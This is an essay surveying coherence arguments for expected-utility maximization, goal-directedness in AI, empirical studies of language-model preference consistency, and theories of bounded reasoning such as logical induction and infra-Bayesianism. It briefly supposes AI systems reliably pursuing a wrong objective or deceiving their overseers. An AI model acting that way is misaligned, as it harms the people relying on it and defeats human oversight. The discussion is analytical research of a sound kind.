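Yudkowsky illustrates incoherence with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she cares only about states, she has paid $150 to end up where she started, which is incoherent if she could have stayed put. But if she cares about histories, she may like travelling in a circle. Ngo therefore infers that Yudkowsky can't have histories in mind.

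Ngo later added a note saying that he was no longer confident that these definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

### Restricting what utility may depend on

We could avoid Shah's conclusion by requiring utility to depend only on states, but this would exclude many ordinary goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No single state of the world shows whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Shah suggested the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

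The restriction also fails to show that the traveller is incoherent. When she gets back to San Francisco, she is older and remembers the trip, so her state is slightly different from when she left. No theorem rules out an agent that cares about such differences, though we would normally ignore them. To call her incoherent, we have to decide which differences matter, and Ngo argues that the standard coherence arguments then no longer apply.

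Defenders of the original argument appeal to training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a program for its results, and a program that spends its resources going in circles usually gets less reward than one that doesn't. Training should therefore remove a preference for circular trips, even though the theorems allow it. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to care about outcomes, at least where their rewards depend on outcomes. But the reason comes from training rather than from the theorems, as Shah's objection requires, and it covers only the kinds of waste that training penalizes.

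### Asking what the agent would choose

Another reply is that we should consider what an agent would do in other situations, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences among all lotteries, including those nobody offers. But Shah's construction already does this, because it uses the robot's entire policy, which specifies what the robot would do after any history.

Suppose we offer a robot two lotteries, A on the left and B on the right, and it chooses A by twitching left. We swap the lotteries, and it twitches left again. It has now chosen A over B and B over A. We could call this inconsistent, or we could say that the robot is indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between all lotteries, its preferences satisfy every axiom, as a rock's do in Thornley's example. We could also say that the robot cares which side a lottery is on, so that "A on the left" and "A on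 the right" are different outcomes.

Hypothetical choices therefore help only if we add a rule about when two choices offer the same options. We needed such a rule for the Allais choices too, because we could redescribe a prize as "nothing, and regret". For people, we can defend a rule by appealing to what it is reasonable to care about, or by asking them what they had in mind. It is harder to defend one for machines, because we can't assume they would care only about what seems reasonable to us.

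### Preferring simple utility functions

The utility function for the twitching robot is useless for prediction, because we have to know what the robot does before we can write it down. On this basis, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* defines a system as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximizer.

We could predict a robot that always twitches with a program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement with the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate, so the robot is not goal-directed. By contrast, most of us would predict a chess program better by asking what we would play if we wanted to win than by working through its code by hand.

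Shah replied that, as an argument about danger, this would also imply that laptops might take over the world, because many people have no better way to predict their laptops than to treat them as having goals. Measuring the length of the shortest program instead makes the definition less dependent on the observer, though the result still varies by up to a constant with the programming language. Another commenter objected that to apply the definition to a proposed AI, we would first have to work out how the AI would behave, and by then we could check directly whether it would deceive us.

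The preference for simple descriptions is a sensible rule for prediction, but it is not part of any coherence theorem. We can use it to decide which systems to call goal-directed once we know something about them. It doesn't show that capable systems will be goal-directed, and the comment leaves that claim for another essay.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) try to base a measurement on a related idea. They compare how likely a policy is to arise from different processes, such as choosing actions at random or nearly maximizing a randomly chosen reward function. They consider a policy more goal-directed if it is more likely to have come from pursuing rewards, especially sparse rewards, which are given in only a few states and so require planning ahead.

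They tested this on 10,000 small artificial environments, typically with ten states and four actions. They found the best policy for half of them, assigned random policies to the rest, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies the classifier rated as goal-directed stayed in place less often and tended to keep more states within reach.

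Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, on mathematics problems. They trained some versions on every token (a word or part of a word) of the text and others on only one or ten tokens. A classifier could distinguish these versions by their internal activity, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the classifier can recognize how a model was trained, but it doesn't show that the model pursues a goal. Xu and Rivera describe their results as preliminary.

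### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks Shah overlooks that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any impossible, and that behaviour may look coherent when the agent isn't. If the robot's twitching results from a conflict between its actual preferences, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function consistent with every twitch.

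She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying each other's company, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to resolve their disagreement eventually and drive off.

Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership whose morning classes he can't attend. Some utility function fits these purchases. But if the program really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and is only weighing the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

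According to Grace, an agent under pressure to become coherent may correct itself, be corrected by its designers, or lose out to more coherent competitors. She expects the resulting preferences to resemble the original ones. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire an unrelated desire, such as riding dolphins. A more coherent agent will also waste less effort working against itself, just as a company achieves more under one chief executive than under three who keep reversing each other's policies. She therefore guesses that more coherent agents will usually be more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

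*Agency and Coherence* illustrates competition with a population of replicators, each with randomly chosen reflexes for changing its surroundings. Some replicators change situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Selection can act against these cycles even if no replicator notices them, as long as the wasted effort reduces a replicator's chances of reproducing. Selection also supplies the restriction that the theorems lack, because it acts on what affects reproduction and not on any preferences a replicator might have about its history.

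Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that it hasn't stopped people from making the Allais choices. She also says that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences, although its makers' preferences or its competitors may have a similar effect.

Shah replied that she had misunderstood his objection. He agreed that an agent which already cares about something has a reason to pursue it more coherently, but he objected to inferring that a machine must care about something because it is intelligent. He thought it plausible, for instance, that a highly capable expert system would have no goals in this sense. Grace then suggested that the pressure probably doesn't affect systems with no goals at all, but pushes systems with weak goals towards stronger ones. Shah broadly agreed, though neither claimed to know how strong the pressure is.

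Ngo was more sceptical. To say that an agent looks coherent but isn't, Grace needs an account of its preferences that doesn't depend on its behaviour. She suggests that an internal feature might count as a preference if it tends to favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, but Ngo considers this another behavioural definition. He compared utility with the "health points" of a character in a computer game. We can prove things about health points, and they are related to real health, but a surgeon couldn't use them to design an artificial liver.

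Ngo is right that we have no good general account of a machine's preferences, but Grace's argument doesn't always depend on one. We can tell from the user's request that the gym membership is a bad deal, and the program's designers would have a reason to fix it whether or not the program has preferences of its own.

### When avoiding exploitation costs too much

A pressure towards coherence may also meet resistance. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the coherence argument in terms of exploitation, meaning trades that lead to a certain loss. In a summary of the paper, Harris lists three claims that the argument needs, all of which Bales rejects:

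- AI will avoid exploitation.
- Avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility.
- We can predict the behaviour of agents that maximize expected utility.

The argument that AI will avoid exploitation is that developers will work hard to make their systems capable and will keep the ones that perform best. Exploitability makes a system less capable, so this process should remove it. Bales replies that the drawbacks of avoiding exploitation can outweigh the benefits.

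Suppose a purchasing program makes 10,000 small trades a day and loses $20 a day because its valuations are inconsistent. If checking each trade costs a cent in computing, the program would spend $100 a day to save $20. Selecting for capability would then favour a program that doesn't check. A trader who knew all the program's valuations could take much more than $20, but the designers have a reason to prevent this only if they expect the program to meet such traders.

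Bales also doubts that every violation of the axioms is a weakness. He imagines a machine that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and would pay a fixed sum to reduce any chance of it, however small. This violates Continuity. A swindler might promise the machine an infinite benefit for £100, but it would still consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

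The argument from cost is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's prediction, which covers only incoherence that people could spot. Such flaws should be easy to find, so developers have more reason to remove them. But a machine without easily detectable flaws may still have many that are hard to find, and we can't assume that a theorem about perfectly coherent agents describes it even approximately.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

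Researchers have begun to test AI systems for coherence directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Their 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, so they asked only about a selection of the most informative pairs. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question several times, swapping the order of the options.

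They then looked for a utility scale that fitted the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they represented each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

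Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, gave more consistent answers in several respects:

- **Cycles.** The probability of a cycle among three options fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. If a model chose at random, it would be 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cyclic.
- **Fit.** A single utility scale predicted the answers of larger models more accurately.
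- **Lotteries.** The utility of a lottery such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" came closer to the average utility of its prizes. The same was true when models had to work out the probabilities themselves, for example by comparing a party's election victory with victories by its individual candidates.
- **Free choices.** When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

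Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activity, with greater accuracy for larger models. This is some evidence that the utilities are more than a summary of the answers, although information can be present in a model without guiding its choices.

The study avoids Shah's objection because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance and asked about the same outcomes repeatedly. A model that answered at random would have failed. The results on cycles and lotteries are therefore evidence about the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

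The evidence on Completeness is much weaker. The models couldn't answer that they had no preference, and Mazeika and colleagues took more decisive answers as a sign of completeness. A model that picks each option half the time may be indifferent or have a preferential gap, and telling which would require the small-improvement test.

The study also relies mainly on models' stated preferences. Even in the open questions, the models only named a choice, and the largest ones may have departed from their highest-utility option in up to 40% of cases. The results also don't show that the models became consistent to avoid losses, since nobody offered them a sequence of trades. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data makes larger models' utilities similar. The models may have learned consistent rankings from human writing, without any pressure to avoid such losses.

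### Do language models make consistent mistakes?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They divide a model's error into bias, which comes from its average behaviour, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts:

error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is the share of the error due to variance. For example, suppose a model repeatedly attempts a programming task with a single test, scoring 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

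| Attempts that pass | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

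Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer and as they took more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

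Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts. But a machine acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The table shows why we should be cautious about this conclusion. With a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that used to fail every time and now passes 60 per cent of the time has become more "incoherent" because it has improved. This may partly explain the results for larger models on hard questions. It doesn't explain the effect of longer reasoning, since accuracy was lower on questions that took longer, and similar when longer and shorter reasoning on the same question were compared.

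The choice of tasks also matters, because Hägele and colleagues believe that theirs rewarded roughly what people wanted. They warn that if developers train a system on a badly chosen objective, bias could come to dominate as the system improves. The study therefore gives little reassurance to the many writers on AI who worry about a capable system that reliably pursues the wrong objective.

The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The second group ranked the ones the first group considered more intelligent as less coherent. Critics object that this notion of coherence favours anything with simple behaviour. A thermostat seems very coherent because it does only one thing, whereas a person with many projects may look disorganized even if they pursue each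 one well.

### Which studies bear on the theorems

These researchers mean different things by "coherence" and related terms, so their results don't contradict each other.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Bearing on the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Whether stated choices fit a single utility scale | Direct for Transitivity and expected utility, weak for Completeness |
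| Hägele and colleagues | Whether a model's errors are the same on each attempt | Little |
| Xu and Rivera | Whether a policy looks like the pursuit of sparse rewards | Indirect: it concerns goals, which the theorems don't require |

How much an agent's behaviour varies does not show whether it violates the axioms. The diner with cyclic preferences might make the same three trades every evening and lose a penny each time, violating the axioms with no variance. An expected-utility agent that is indifferent between two options may choose either, so its behaviour can vary a lot without violating them. If people wanted it to take one of those options, Hägele and colleagues would count its varying choices as incoherent errors, although it never acts against its own preferences.

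A larger model may therefore rank outcomes more consistently than a smaller one but still fail in less predictable ways on long tasks. To test the coherence argument itself, researchers would have to offer models sequences of trades like the dean's, in which the models could lose something they have been shown to pursue, and see whether more capable models lose less.

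## Theories for reasoners with limited knowledge and computing power

Because the laws of probability give every logical truth a credence of 1, an agent that obeys them must know everything that follows from what it believes. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. No person or machine satisfies it, so several researchers have built theories with weaker requirements.

### Logical omniscience

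Nobody has calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, though the axioms of arithmetic determine what it is. A credence of 0.5 that the digit is 1 seems sensible.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use a similar example to show that the laws of probability forbid such a credence. If the claim about the digit is true, it follows from the axioms, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A claim can't be less probable than something that implies it, so the agent must be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent must give it a credence of 0.

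The standard Dutch book argument leads to the same requirement. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in a claim about the digit will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can choose the winning side and be certain of taking 50 cents from her. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that she doesn't.

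Some probabilities cannot be calculated even with unlimited time. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of probabilities that covered a language rich enough for science and that people could use, ideally by calculating the probabilities. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these aims conflict once the language includes arithmetic. In a well-known framework from 1982, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. A formula that defined these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that.

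Mercier and colleagues then weaken the framework by basing it on what the axioms can prove instead of on what is true. Some formulas can define probabilities of this weaker kind, but no program can calculate them. If a program could, we could use it to find the rough probability of each sentence and sort the sentences into those above and below one half. This would separate all the provable sentences from all the refutable ones, which logicians have shown no program can do.

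### Garrabrant induction

Garrabrant induction, also called logical induction, drops the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability at every moment. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute require only that nobody can exploit the credences too easily.

As in Dutch book arguments, credences are prices at which the reasoner will buy and sell, but here they are prices in a market with a share for each sentence. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

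A trader is a strategy that places orders based on the prices so far. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of one day's orders from a trader that uses some arithmetic and treats Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as overpriced.

| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | Buy 4 shares |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | Sell 3 shares |
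| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | Sell 1 share |

The trader pays 4 × $0.90 − 3 × $0.05 − $0.98 = $2.47. The holdings are worth $4 − $1 = $3 if the conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader gains either way.

We can't always wait for a proof before counting such gains, because some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true but can't prove either. Buying ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, costs $5, and together the shares are worth at least $10. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but can rise without limit.

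For example, say the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on, each new share adds 50 cents of profit.

The theory imposes a single condition, the logical induction criterion:

**No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.**

A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to prepare its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

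Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can satisfy this criterion. Each day, the program considers more traders from a list of all the efficiently computable ones. It gives each trader a budget and combines their orders into those of a single firm. Then it looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. For example, a share in the sentence "This sentence's price today is below 50 cents" is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. Traders should therefore buy when the price is below 50 cents and sell when it isn't. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. If their orders shrink gradually and pass through zero, there is a price at which they don't trade.

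### What the criterion guarantees

Every price must eventually settle. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60. The final prices also obey the laws of probability, since a trader could profit from any lasting violation.

More surprisingly, the reasoner learns patterns before it sees the proofs. For example, a slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. We can prove it for a particular input only by running the program, which may take years. The reasoner will still learn to give a high credence to "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" by day n. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict the distant binary digits of π, its credence that such a digit is 1 will approach 0.5.

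None of this determines what the credences will be on a particular day. The reasoner may price a claim and its negation at 60 cents each today, and a trader can gain 20 cents by selling it both. We also cannot generally calculate how long such errors will last. If a program could calculate how long any provable sentence would take to reach any given price below $1, we could use it to decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that.

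So the criterion rules out unlimited losses to efficient traders who risk a limited amount, but it allows finite losses, even large ones. The bookmaker who knows one digit of π can therefore still win 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their method has "abysmal runtime" and doesn't determine which questions deserve thought. It also can't always become certain of a general law by checking more and more of its instances. No computable method can do this if its credences are to become coherent in the limit. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents the theory as a partial solution to the problem.

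Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests applying Garrabrant induction to programs that deal with unfamiliar programs. Such a program may need some degree of confidence about what the other will do before it can prove anything. Garrabrant induction describes precisely how that confidence could change as proofs become available, but it is too slow to run in its current form.

### Radical probabilism

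Bayes' rule applies only when evidence makes an agent certain of some claim. Jeffrey thought that experience often changes an agent's credences without doing this. For example, when a woman answers the phone on a bad line, her credence that the caller is her sister may rise from 0.3 to 0.8 without her becoming certain of any claim.

Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. Say she thinks a visit this weekend has probability 0.5 if the caller is her sister and 0.1 if not. If these conditional credences stay the same, her credence in a visit rises from 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

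Radical probabilism goes further and allows any change from one set of probabilistic credences to another. The main restriction comes from what the agent expects of its own future credences. If the woman's credence in a visit is 0.5 today and she is certain it will be 0.6 tomorrow, a bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket from her for 50 cents now and sell it back for 60 cents tomorrow. To avoid this, her present credence must equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. For instance, she might expect 0.6 with probability 3/4 and 0.2 with probability 1/4:

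3/4 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.5

Anyone who is certain to follow Bayes' rule meets this condition, but people who change their minds in other ways can meet it too. Anyone who meets it must also be almost certain that her credences will eventually settle down. Even if someone has no expectations about her future credences, they must not swing between two values forever, or a trader could buy low and sell high without limit, as in Garrabrant's market.

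The averaging condition has exceptions. The man who has taken a drug that will convince him he can fly should not believe now that he can. In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth (2023) considers a more ordinary case, a person who is unsure how she will respond to evidence. For example, she may suspect that she will expect tails next after seeing a fair coin land heads. Neth shows that such uncertainty can lead to choices that together guarantee a loss, and argues that these choices aren't always irrational.

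Neth compares these choices to buying insurance. Someone who insures her house and has no fire has lost the premium, whatever else happened. Similarly, someone may pay to protect herself against a mistake that she then doesn't make. Neth also thinks this uncertainty can justify refusing free information, as when a teacher prefers not to know whose paper he is grading. An ideal Bayesian who was certain to update correctly would not have this reason to refuse it.

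Radical probabilism can seem too permissive. If the woman's credence had jumped to 0.8 on a whim, she would have broken no rule as long as she hadn't expected the jump. A defender of Bayes' rule can also say that she learned that the voice sounded a certain way and should update on that. This reply assumes that she already had a credence that she would hear exactly that sound, which is hard to believe of anyone.

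The theory also does not help with the digit of π. It drops Bayes' rule but still requires credences to be probabilities at every moment, so a reasoner who meets this requirement has nothing to learn from further calculation. Garrabrant induction allows such learning by relaxing that requirement too.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Garrabrant induction assigns credences but does not make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, say that using these credences to maximize expected utility fails because it is difficult to work out what would happen if the agent chose differently.

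Assuming logical omniscience can lead to a contradiction. In one example, an agent can take half a point for certain or open a box, which contains one point if the agent's program takes the half point in this situation and nothing otherwise. If the agent knows that it will take the half point, it knows that the box is full, so it should open the box. If it knows that it will open the box, it knows that the box is empty, so it should take the half point. An agent that knows what its own program will do and always picks the better option therefore can't exist.

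Their alternative is an agent that learns over an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The agent consults a list of hypotheses, each of which consists of a recommended option and the reward to expect from it.

The agent can choose among hypotheses by auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. All hypotheses also receive small allowances, so any that keeps bidding high gets more chances to decide.

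Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a payment of 0.4 and a payment equal to a distant binary digit of π, with a new digit each time. Three hypotheses might bid.

| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward | Average change in wealth per win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the digit | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Take the digit | 0.49 | 0.5 | +0.01 |
| Take the payment | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first hypothesis wins until it runs out of money. After that, the second usually wins and the agent takes the digit. If the payment were 0.6, a hypothesis that promised 0.6 would outbid the second, and the agent would usually take the payment. The agent has learned to value the digit at about 0.5 without calculating it in advance, whereas standard Bayesian theory can only recommend calculating it.

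The auction is one way to meet a more general standard with two parts. First, the agent's estimates of its rewards must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and the rewards the agent gets must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if such an agent can always easily identify an option that guarantees a given reward, its long-run average reward will be at least that high. This gives the agent some protection against loss. In the box example, it eventually takes the half point almost every time.

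Because this guarantee concerns averages, the total loss may grow without limit. For example, an agent that could get 1 point every round might get nothing on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It would lose 100 points in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million, but its average loss per round would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 and approach zero.

The guarantee also applies to only one decision at a time. The agent learns to get the best reward available now, even if its choice leads to worse options later, so it may follow a dominated strategy over a series of decisions.

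The theory gives little guidance on early or unusual decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could determine the odds at which we should bet on Goldbach's conjecture. They also prove that when two agents that follow the theory play a game against each other, their play may settle arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. The agents can therefore cooperate where standard theory predicts that they won't, but their behaviour is also hard to predict.

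The agent doesn't need separate credences and utilities, or a reward assigned to each option it didn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their standard could also give it coherent beliefs like those of a Garrabrant inductor.

### Imprecise credences

An agent may also have too little evidence for a precise credence, however much it calculates. Suppose an urn contains ten balls. Four are white, and the other six are green or blue in an unknown proportion. We can represent the agent's beliefs with seven probability functions, one for each possible number of green balls. Its credence in drawing green is then imprecise and ranges from 0 to 0.6.

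She needs a rule for choosing with these functions. She could prefer one bet to another only when it has a higher expected value on every function, which would leave preferential gaps and violate Completeness. Or she could judge each bet by its lowest expected value across the functions. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this second rule in 1989. It satisfies Completeness and Transitivity but only a weaker form of Independence, and it permits the Ellsberg choices.

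The worst-case rule causes problems when she learns something. Imagine someone draws a ball. If it is blue, she wins $10. If it isn't, she hears only that it isn't blue, then bets on white or green and wins $10 if she is right. The table gives her expected winnings when she makes her plan and after she hears that the ball isn't blue.

| Green balls | Plan to bet on white | Plan to bet on green | Bet on white after the news | Bet on green after the news |
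|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $6 | $10 | $0 |
| 3 | $7 | $6 | $5.71 | $4.29 |
| 6 | $4 | $6 | $4 | $6 |
| Worst case | $4 | $6 | $4 | $0 |

Before the draw, she plans to bet on green, because green and blue make up six of the ten balls however they are divided. After the news, she updates each probability function by Bayes' rule. There might be no green balls, so she now bets on white. If she had foreseen this, she would have paid almost $2 to fix her bet on green in advance, although she could have made the same bet for free.

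### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which uses the worst-case rule but changes how the agent updates. For each probability function, the agent keeps the original chances of white and green instead of scaling them up to add to 1. It then adds what it would have won on average from the possibility it has ruled out.

With g green balls, the chance of blue was (6 − g)/10, which was worth $(6 − g). After the news, the two bets are worth:

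- White: $4 + $(6 − g) = $(10 − g), which is $4 in the worst case
- Green: $g + $(6 − g) = $6 in every case

The agent therefore keeps to its plan and bets on green.

Kosoy and Appel mainly wanted to remove the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world completely. An agent is part of the world and usually much smaller than it, so it can't store a complete description. In their theory, a hypothesis may describe only part of what happens. For example, it might require every second digit in a sequence to be 0 and allow the other digits to be anything, so it corresponds to a set of probability distributions. The agent can learn that the pattern holds without explaining the other digits.

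An agent that chooses this way never follows a plan if another available plan would pay more in every case. But it may be indifferent between a plan and one that is better in some cases and worse in none. For instance, it would see no advantage in a free ticket that pays $10 if the ball is green, because the ticket is worth nothing in the worst case.

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that imprecise credences can lead people to turn down a sure gain. Suppose a dealer offers a ticket that pays $10 on green for $2, and another that pays $10 on white or blue for $7. Under the probabilities least favourable to each ticket, the first loses $2 on average and the second loses $3, so an agent that considers them separately refuses both. Together they cost $9 and always pay $10, so an infra-Bayesian agent that expects both offers will buy both tickets. If the second offer comes as a surprise,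 the agent will already have refused the first and will miss the $1 gain.

Its way of updating also conflicts with Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability. If blue had paid nothing, the agent would bet on white after hearing the same news. So its choice depends on a prize it can no longer win. Gustafsson would call this irrational, but a resolute chooser would say this dependence is why the agent can keep to a good plan.

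A more practical worry is that the agent is too cautious. It won't pay even $1 for the ticket on green, although the ticket might be worth $6 on average. If the set of distributions is wide enough, every risky option looks terrible to the agent, so its behaviour depends heavily on how the designer chooses the set.

In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved general bounds on how much reward an agent loses while it learns from hypotheses of this kind, even if the environment behaves as unfavourably as the hypotheses allow. They did not address how much computation the learning requires. Infra-Bayesianism therefore lets an agent know less about the world, but finding the worst case across a large set of distributions may be as hard as a Bayesian agent's calculations.

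## Theories that build an agent from parts, or join beliefs to goals

In Garrabrant induction and bounded inductive rationality, one reasoner is made up of many traders or hypotheses that compete only over how well they predict. The members of a family differ in what they want as well as in what they predict, and one person can have conflicting desires. Several writers have tried to work out what kind of agent such parts would form if they had to act as one.

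### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an answer for parts that are all expected-utility agents. He assumed that the group is one too, and that it respects unanimity: if every member ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the group. According to Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, the group's utility function must then have the form

U = b + a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ,

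where none of the numbers a₁ to aₙ is negative. The constant b makes no difference to any choice, so the group maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The group's utility is a weighted sum because the options include lotteries. Unanimity implies that if every member is indifferent between two options, the group is too, so its utility depends only on theirs. If we toss a fair coin between two options, each member's utility for the toss is halfway between her utilities for the options, and the group's must be as well. For a biased coin, the averages are weighted by the coin's probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, behaves this way for every coin. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

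### Dividing a cake

Ngo argues that groups of this kind are too rigid. In his example, Alice and Bob have ten slices of cake, and each values cake linearly, so every extra slice is worth as much to them as the last.

| Alice's slices | Bob's slices | Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Sum with equal weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 5.4 | 5 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
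| 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

If a group maximizes a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's shares of a cake, it gives Alice the whole cake when her weight is even slightly higher than Bob's. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent between all ways of dividing the cake, and anyone could persuade it to give Bob everything by offering a crumb more cake. If the group instead maximizes the product of their shares, it divides the cake evenly.

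Now suppose nobody can cut the cake. The group values a lottery by multiplying the numbers of slices its two members can expect. A fair coin toss for the cake is worth 5 × 5 = 25, while giving the cake to either member is worth 10 × 0 = 0. So the group prefers the toss to either of its possible results.

The group's preference for the coin toss breaks Independence. The group is indifferent between "Alice gets the cake" and "Bob gets the cake". If we mix each of these equally with "Bob gets the cake", the first becomes the coin toss and the second stays the same. By Independence, the group should be indifferent between these mixtures too. An expected-utility agent values a toss at the average of its results, so it can never prefer the toss to both results.

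A group can divide a cake evenly without breaking Independence if it treats the product of its members' actual shares as the utility of each outcome, but it then breaks unanimity. Suppose Alice and Bob's group can choose between five slices each and a coin toss whose winner gets all twelve slices. Both prefer the toss because it gives them six slices on average. The group values five slices each at 5 × 5 = 25 and either result of the toss at 12 × 0 = 0, so it chooses five slices each.

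### Geometric rationality

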